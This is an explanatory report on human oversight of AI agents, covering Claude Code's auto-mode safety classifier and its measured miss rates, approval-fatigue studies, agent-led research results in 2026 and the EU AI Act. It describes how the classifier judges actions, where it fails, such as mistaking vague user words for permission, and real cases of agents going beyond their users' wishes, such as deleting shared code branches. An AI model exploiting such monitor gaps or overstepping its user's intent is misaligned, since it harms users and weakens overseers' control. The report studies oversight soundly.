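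The main drawback of enforcing approval is that it takes up the user's time. A person who must approve hundreds of deletions may decide it's quicker to sort the inbox by hand, which is presumably why so many people choose "allow always". Some newer products let a second model decide, as in Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code. Products can also save time by enforcing approval only for actions that are hard to undo. An agent could then read and sort thousands of messages alone and request approval once, with a complete list, before deleting any.

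### Who decides what in Auto-GPT and OpenClaw

| Question | Auto-GPT | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user, at the start of a run | The user, by message at any time or through instructions for scheduled work |
| Who chooses the next step? | The model, one command at a time | The model, with guidance from its memory files and any installed skills |
| Who ends the run? | The model, the user or an optional limit on cycles | The model ends each task, with no step limit by default; the daemon runs until someone stops it |
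| What persists between runs? | Files and a saved state, which do nothing until the user resumes the agent | Memory files, schedules and the daemon itself |
| Which steps need a person? | Every command by default, and none in continuous mode | Certain actions, such as shell commands, unless the user has allowed them permanently |

The two programs also differ in how users give up approval. An Auto-GPT user had to start the program in continuous mode, which its guide marked with a skull and a warning. An OpenClaw user can choose "allow always" for one type of action after another, each time to remove a single interruption, until the agent rarely needs approval.

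## Claude Code: what approval by a person is worth

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve most commands and edits one at a time. Since August 2026, a second language model has made most of these decisions by default. Anthropic's main evidence for the change was an experiment in which that model blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%.

### How Claude Code asks for permission

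Claude Code runs an agent loop in a terminal, a code editor or a desktop app. Its permission mode determines which tool calls the harness runs immediately and which it holds for a person's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode holds most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reading files inside the project needs no approval.

Users who find this too slow can choose a mode that lets the model edit, move and delete files in the project freely but still needs approval for most other commands. Another mode, bypassPermissions, turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks. Users can also write rules that allow, refuse or always require approval for particular commands, much as developers can with LangChain's approval middleware. Rules that refuse a command apply in every mode.

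Plan mode moves approval earlier. The model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user accepts the plan. The user can rewrite it, send it back for more work, or accept it and choose whether to also review each edit.

Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces a person's approval with an automated check, as an optional preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from August 14. By late November it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can switch back to Manual mode with a keystroke.

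### How the automated check works

The check is a language model used as a classifier. It reads a proposed action and either allows or blocks it. Many tool calls never reach the classifier. The harness first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, where version control lets the user review them later. The classifier judges most of what is left, such as shell commands and web requests.

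Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case from the company's incident log. Someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent tried to delete branches from a shared server. In auto mode, the same request would go roughly like this:

1. Claude lists the branches on the server. This only reads information, so the harness runs the command.
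2. Claude selects the branches whose names match a pattern and issues a command to delete them.
3. The classifier gives a quick verdict of a single token. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking, and it flags the command.
4. The classifier looks at the same material again and writes out its reasoning. The request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so it blocks the command.
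5. The harness returns the refusal to Claude with a reason. Claude can then look for a safer approach, such as showing the user the list.

Adding the second stage reduces false alarms, but the check then misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic had also collected 52 real cases in which Claude went further than its user wanted. The first stage alone let 6.6% of these through, and the two stages together let 17% through.

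Those figures come from an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who types "clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request (a proposed code change) and has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of Claude's tool calls. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision, and it does not receive tool results, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The drawback is that if Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether Claude found that name in a search or made it up.

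After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Once the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

A user can also set limits in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the restriction is lost if compaction removes that message. Summer Yue believed that compaction had removed her instruction telling her OpenClaw agent to wait. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks the command.

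### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

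The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused six that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

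If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). That is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers also became less careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but not the low starting rate, because the testers had seen few prompts by then.

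The set-up limits what these figures show about ordinary work. The paid testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and might not have known which files mattered. A developer whose own database is at risk may read the prompts more carefully than they did, but someone who has answered such prompts every day for a year may read them less carefully. Either effect would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

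Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that one tester in seven was consistently careful, or that every tester was careful about one time in seven. Choosing reviewers well would help an employer only in the first case. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a full comparison with the classifier would need.

The programmer Simon Willison was persuaded that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, so a replication by someone else would be useful.

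### Prompts, plans and harm in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because most proposed commands are harmless and a person who read every one closely would also approve nearly all of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people look harder at plans, which is plausible because a plan describes in ordinary language what will happen to their project. But the two kinds of refusal differ because sending a plan back is the normal way to ask for a change, so many of those rejections may be requests for revision rather than cases where the user found a mistake.

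Many users had stopped reviewing actions before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. The rule often covered every Python or Node.js program, which in practice lets the model run almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, so it added a check for users who had them.

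Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

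These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. They may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would raise the rate of harm in that mode even if the approval prompts prevented some harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode's rate would look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is not enough on its own to justify the change of default.

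Outside testers have also attacked auto mode deliberately, and it stopped most of their attempts, though not all.

### Why people stop reading

Developers use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people answer so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approval defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

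Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its requests for approval carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who had not (70% against 43%). They were still more likely to do so after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

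Weak review is partly due to the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of damage to files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31 the prompt gave too little information, because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but setup.py can contain any instructions.

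More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500. In the second, routine requests use up attention that the person needs for the dangerous one. If Anthropic's rates of 17% and 5% applied generally, a dangerous command would be about three times as likely to be caught near the start of a session as after 50 prompts.

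Human reviewers did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

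Yan's counts imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. Automated review blocked about 54% and standing rules about 40%. The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when asked. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in that group.

People in Yan's study thus caught several times as large a share as Anthropic's testers, and did about as well as the automated review. But they worked under easier conditions. They saw at most 18 requests, each written in everyday terms, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which was often enough to keep them alert. A developer may see hundreds of shell commands before a dangerous one. Approval seems to be worth much more when requests are few and readable.

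### How experienced users intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers how people used Claude Code before auto mode was the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user), compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

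The evidence for active watching is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the same result to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns and let about ten in eleven run without interruption. When they stop approving each step, they lose the chance to refuse a command at a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or excessive (17%).

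Claude also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic presented these pauses as an important form of oversight. Auto mode now works against them to some extent, because it encourages Claude to keep going without clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This saves users time but gives them fewer natural moments to notice that the work has gone in the wrong direction.

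### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

Fewer prompts would solve the problem if the person could still step in when it mattered. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" and doubt that people keep this ability after using agents for a long time.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that industrial automation takes away the practice operators need to supervise it competently. The more an automatic system does, the less its operator practises the work, but the operator still has to take over in the rare and difficult cases that the system cannot handle.

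Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse in two ways. An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than a person can follow, so people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads fluently. Over time, people who hand over the hard parts of a job also lose the skill to judge them, and beginners may never acquire it.

They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. A tired user approves a plan after a glance. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success and trains the next model on it, the model learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users approve these even faster, which makes the training signal even worse.

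Beyond better prompts, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a product could have users write down their own view before they see the agent's, or group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI and stop rewarding volume of output. Employers could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's experiment did with paid testers, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that doing this to staff amounts to workplace surveillance.

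Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these would help, but say that a person whose judgement has weakened will also judge explanations badly. The third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this is an assumption about future systems and that oversight is still needed now.

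The argument combines two effects, one better supported than the other. Fatigue within a session has direct support, including the fall from 17% to 5%. For the loss of skill over months, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of chatbots and older kinds of automation, and on users' self-reports. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises the closest evidence on coding agents, an experiment with students. Students who used agents did better on a first task but understood the code less well, and they lost most of their advantage when they had to extend it without an agent. This shows weak understanding of one program rather than a general decline in skill, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

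### Plans, boundaries and finished work

The main reply is that people now exercise their judgement elsewhere. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from April 2026, argues that plan mode shifts oversight "from the individual step to the overall strategy", where users most want a say. Mitchell and colleagues cite that document but think it overlooks what people need to stay engaged over a long session, since the user contributes mostly at the start and the agent then decides when to consult them again.

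Usage data support the claim that people still decide what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each decision to the user or Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

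*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found the same spread of effort in interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Answering approval prompts was a small part of their oversight, which also included setting limits before the agent started, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result.

Companies that use auto mode also have people check some of the agent's work. Vorwerck's account, which Anthropic published to promote the feature, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting for review in the morning. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns auto mode off and checks every tool call when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, does not let the classifier approve messages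 to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Each of these places has its own weaknesses. An agent may run commands that differ from its plan. There can also be too much finished code to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reviewing code also cannot reveal an action that left no trace in it, such as a command that read a password or deleted a backup. Only a check on the action itself can catch that, which is the strongest argument for automated checks on actions.

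Judging a plan also takes knowledge of the subject. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, users whom Claude rated as novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those it rated as intermediate or above. Moving from approving steps to approving plans is sensible if people keep that knowledge while they use agents. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right that people gradually lose it, they will also get worse at reviewing plans, though more slowly than at reading prompts.

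The two sides disagree less about the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve a person's attention for decisions that need it, and they support automatic checks for the rest. They object that removing interruptions does nothing to keep people capable, and auto mode has no feature meant for that.

### The five questions, before and after auto mode

The user still sets the goal. Standing instructions in a project file called CLAUDE.md shape how Claude pursues it, and in plan mode the user also approves the approach.

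Claude chooses the next step in both modes, within the user's rules. The classifier takes over the veto that the user has in Manual mode. If it refuses a step, Claude works out what to try instead.

A run usually ends when Claude gives an answer without a tool call, and the user can interrupt it before then. After repeated blocks, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. When it runs as part of an automated script, there may be nobody to ask. The early version of auto mode ended the run in that case, but according to the documentation from late November, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working.

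Between runs, the harness keeps the user's settings, permission rules, CLAUDE.md and transcripts of past sessions. A refusal rule therefore applies tomorrow as well.

In Manual mode, a person must approve most edits and commands. In auto mode, few steps need approval unless the user has written a rule that requires it. The harness prompts the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project folder, and again after repeated blocks. Whether a person reviews the plan beforehand or the code afterwards depends on the user, the employer and, for some high-risk uses, the law.

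## Research led by agents in 2026: who set the problem and who checked the result

Language models did most of the intellectual work behind several research results in 2026. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures. In September, it announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. In November, three computer scientists solved a decades-old problem and credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In all three cases, people decided what to work on, checked the result and published it under their own names.

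### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its supposed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers. Nobody was using it yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard and had published it so that outsiders could look for flaws.

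Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, which experts had reviewed for two years. The attack cuts the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security.

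The project was run by one Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The harness resembled Claude Code's and let several agents work together in a sandbox, with mathematical software and access to published papers. The agents read the literature, developed the attack and wrote a program to test it from start to finish. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to track ideas and which software libraries to use for checks.

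The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The 60 hours are not comparable with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes people. One agent looked into the key idea and wrongly rejected it as infeasible. A second agent made it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was effective.

The result was easy to check, because anyone can generate a small HAWK key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic also consulted academics, told HAWK's designers in June and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list in July. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is stronger evidence that the attack works than Anthropic's own tests.

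Anthropic published a second result on the same day that was much harder to check. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can test it by running it. The model found the faster attack in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first.

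A researcher also had to persuade the model to attempt the problem. The model first reported that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher, and later proposed switching to a different one. The researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing. After settling on the 7-round version, the researcher sent only three substantive prompts in three days. None contained any cryptography, but without them the model might well have abandoned the problem.

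### The enzyme search and the Copenhagen dispute

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biologists have built several laboratory techniques on them. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all at Anthropic, chose this enzyme family to test whether agents could search very large DNA databases. In such searches, programs normally sort sequences by features fixed in advance, and a human expert then looks for oddities the programs were not designed to detect. The team wanted to find out whether a language model could also do some of the expert's work.

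*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave Claude Mythos 5 one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second agent reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input.

During a side investigation, an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system used in gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

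People did more in the second phase. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report's statement that "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

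Anthropic has not described the human role consistently. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic also wrote that the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", which leaves out the analysis they directed in the second phase. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These accounts are compatible only if "found" refers to the first sighting of the repeats and not to the analysis that turned the sighting into a scientific result.

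The agents also decided which candidates people would read about. They scored 3,564 candidate families of partner proteins and filed 19 reports. A scientist reading those reports can reject a bad one, but can't recover a good candidate that the agents never wrote up. In the HAWK project, for example, one of the agents rejected the idea that eventually worked.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. His team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 but had not published its findings, and he said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material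 to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

In October, the CNN article *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (Hunt, 2026) quoted Mestre as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

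Even if Mestre's team saw the repeats first, the agents could still have found them without help. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude picked out the pattern directly from the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence that the agent did not simply recall a known answer, but they give little evidence of how much the brief and the choice of data had narrowed the search. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot yet compare the two teams' work, because Mestre's is unpublished.

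For the same reason, the agent could not have found the Copenhagen work in its literature search. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." If he meant the repeats as well as the enzymes, a few phone calls would have been a better test of the novelty claim than any search of published papers.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them. He also pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the paper's six authors. His description fits the second phase better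 than the first, because no expert intervened in the first phase once the search had started.

### The spanning-tree algorithm and computer-checked proofs

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is a minimum spanning tree. In 1995, researchers found a method whose expected running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle found a method that is extremely close to that speed and uses no randomness. Whether a method without randomness could fully match that speed was a standard open problem.

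Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the problem on November 23, 2026, with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Their account is easier to believe than one from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in giving Claude credit, because they gave up credit they could have claimed.

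Software can now do part of the verifying. A proof checker such as Lean checks whether each step of a proof written in its formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results. A related paper from the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), came with Lean files for its results on finding shortest routes through a network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra helped with some of the proofs and the writing.

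Nobody has to read a Lean proof line by line to know that it is valid, but someone still has to read the statement that Lean checked and decide whether it means what the paper claims. For the spanning-tree problem, a formal statement would have to define a network, its lowest-weight spanning tree and a step of computation. If the definition of a step left out comparing two weights, Lean could accept a proof about running time that had little to do with how long a real program takes. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading them is less work, but the reader has to understand the problem.

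A proof checker also cannot determine whether a result is new or worth having, and a valid formal proof may be almost unreadable. Khanna, Putterman and Song's simplifications and clarifications would therefore have been useful even if a computer had checked the proof.

The attack on HAWK could be tested in a comparable way, because a program either recovers the key or fails. The attack on weakened AES had no such test, and a formal proof might have saved much of the month two people spent on it. A formal proof would not have helped with ART, where the open question is what an enzyme does inside a virus.

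### Why people kept these steps

The table sets out who did what in each case.

| | HAWK attack | Enzyme search | Spanning-tree algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | Anthropic, from the schemes NIST had opened to review | Anthropic's scientists | The authors, from the field's known open problems |
| Supplied data and tools | Anthropic: a sandbox, mathematical software and published papers | Anthropic: a protein database and later a laboratory | OpenAI supplied the model; the problem needed no data |
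| Had the main idea | Claude agents | A Claude agent, though Mestre's team reports seeing the repeats earlier | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Judged the result | The agents' test program, academics and HAWK's designers | Reviewing agents, then Anthropic's scientists; outside biologists disagree about its importance | The three authors |
| Answered for it | Anthropic | Six Anthropic scientists | The three authors |

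People kept some of these steps because the model could not do them well enough. One way to identify them is to ask whether a more capable model would take them over. A better model would presumably have kept working on AES without encouragement and needed less advice on keeping track of its ideas.

Anthropic's *agents in biology* reports that even the strongest models one team tested could not retrieve virus sequences from a public database accurately enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the models a conventional program for the job. Once people had supplied this tool, they did not have to do the retrieval themselves in every run.

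Other steps required access that the agents lacked. They had no laboratory, no research budget and no way to learn what the Copenhagen team had left unpublished. Amodei said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment, "but we aren't doing that today". Even a more intelligent agent would need a laboratory's owner to give it access.

People did most of the checking so that the results could be trusted. Mythos Preview had already tested its AES attack mathematically and by computation, but the researchers were not willing to publish on that basis. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, people chose two of the design targets so that Claude could not draw on known solutions. Claude could also have picked targets, but that would have made the test less convincing.

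People distrust models partly because models make mistakes, so trust and ability are hard to separate. If a model's cryptographic arguments had been right a thousand times in a row, researchers would probably spend less than a month checking the next one. A Lean proof or a test that anyone can run lets people trust a result without trusting the model that produced it.

Responsibility depends much less on how good the model is. Someone had to decide when to tell HAWK's designers and when to tell the public. A model could have drafted the messages and proposed the dates, but Anthropic would have faced the consequences of publishing too early. When Mestre objected to the ART announcement, Anthropic had to reply, and the paper lists two of its six authors as contacts.

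Being responsible for a result also requires understanding it, because an author who cannot follow a proof cannot answer a reader who finds a gap in it. The AES researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the attack and write the paper. If people stop acquiring such knowledge, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, they could keep publishing results under their names that they can no longer defend.

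### More ideas than people can test

Anthropic expects that human researchers may become the bottleneck in cryptography, as models produce results faster than people can assess whether they are valid, new and useful. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of a similar bottleneck in other sciences when they surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

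The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and cannot establish that AI caused the backlogs. Google and Google DeepMind, which both develop AI, produced it with MIT FutureTech. A backlog can also grow while testing speeds up, if new ideas arrive even faster.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. If AI does that part 100 times faster, the whole project takes 0.95 + 0.05/100 = 0.9505 of its original time, a saving of just under 5%.

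The AES attack took about a week to find and about four weeks to check. Halving the checking time would have saved about two weeks, twice as much as finding the attack instantly. Blekhman's example from industry is Capable, a start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six components is AI drug design, and the others include rapid synthesis, quality control and tests on cells and mice.

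### The five questions in research

People set the goal in all three cases, though in varying detail. The spanning-tree problem was already stated precisely. In the enzyme case, the agents had to decide what would count as interesting, and they could open new tasks within the brief.

The model chose most of the next steps, and nobody approved individual commands during the enzyme search. In the project's second phase, people directed the analysis and Claude carried it out.

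The agents ended the enzyme search by filing their reports. In the HAWK project, the agents agreed that they had found an attack and then verified it. In the AES work, the model was ready to stop but the researcher made it continue, so a person decided when to stop.

Agents used written reports to continue work from one session to the next. In the AES project, later agents read what earlier ones had tried, along with critiques of it. Mestre's complaint raises the possibility that information can also carry over through training, with one user's conversations influencing what a later model does for someone else. Anthropic denies that this happened.

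People were needed for the laboratory work and for the decisions about disclosure and publication. The attack on HAWK needed little human checking because anyone could test it by running a program, but the attack on AES needed a lot. For ART, the most important check has not been done yet, because it depends on experiments that show what the enzyme does.

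## Rules that require a person: the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework for agents

In the cases so far, companies and users decided which steps needed a person. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, limits that choice by requiring human oversight of AI in certain uses, such as hiring. It covers agents but doesn't treat them as a special category. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, with much more detail about when an agent should wait for approval.

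### A law about AI systems in general

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out what counts as an AI system under the Act. The system must run on a machine, its design must allow for "varying levels of autonomy", and it must work out from its input how to produce results, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and it may, but need not, adapt after deployment.

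"Agent" was not among the 68 terms the article originally defined. Its definition of an AI system requires neither a loop nor tools, so a chatbot that answers one question and an OpenClaw agent that runs for months would both very likely qualify. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed case.

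The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes the term "Agentic AI" in a list of codes. The codes show which kinds of AI an outside assessment body is qualified to examine, and agentic AI comes under emerging technologies that no other code covers. This code places no duties on people who make or use agents.

The oversight duties depend on what a system is for. They apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second is AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. A coding agent that repairs a shop's website would not normally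 be high-risk, but an agent built on the same model to screen job applicants would be.

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses it. People who use an agent for private purposes, such as sorting their own email with OpenClaw, are not deployers.

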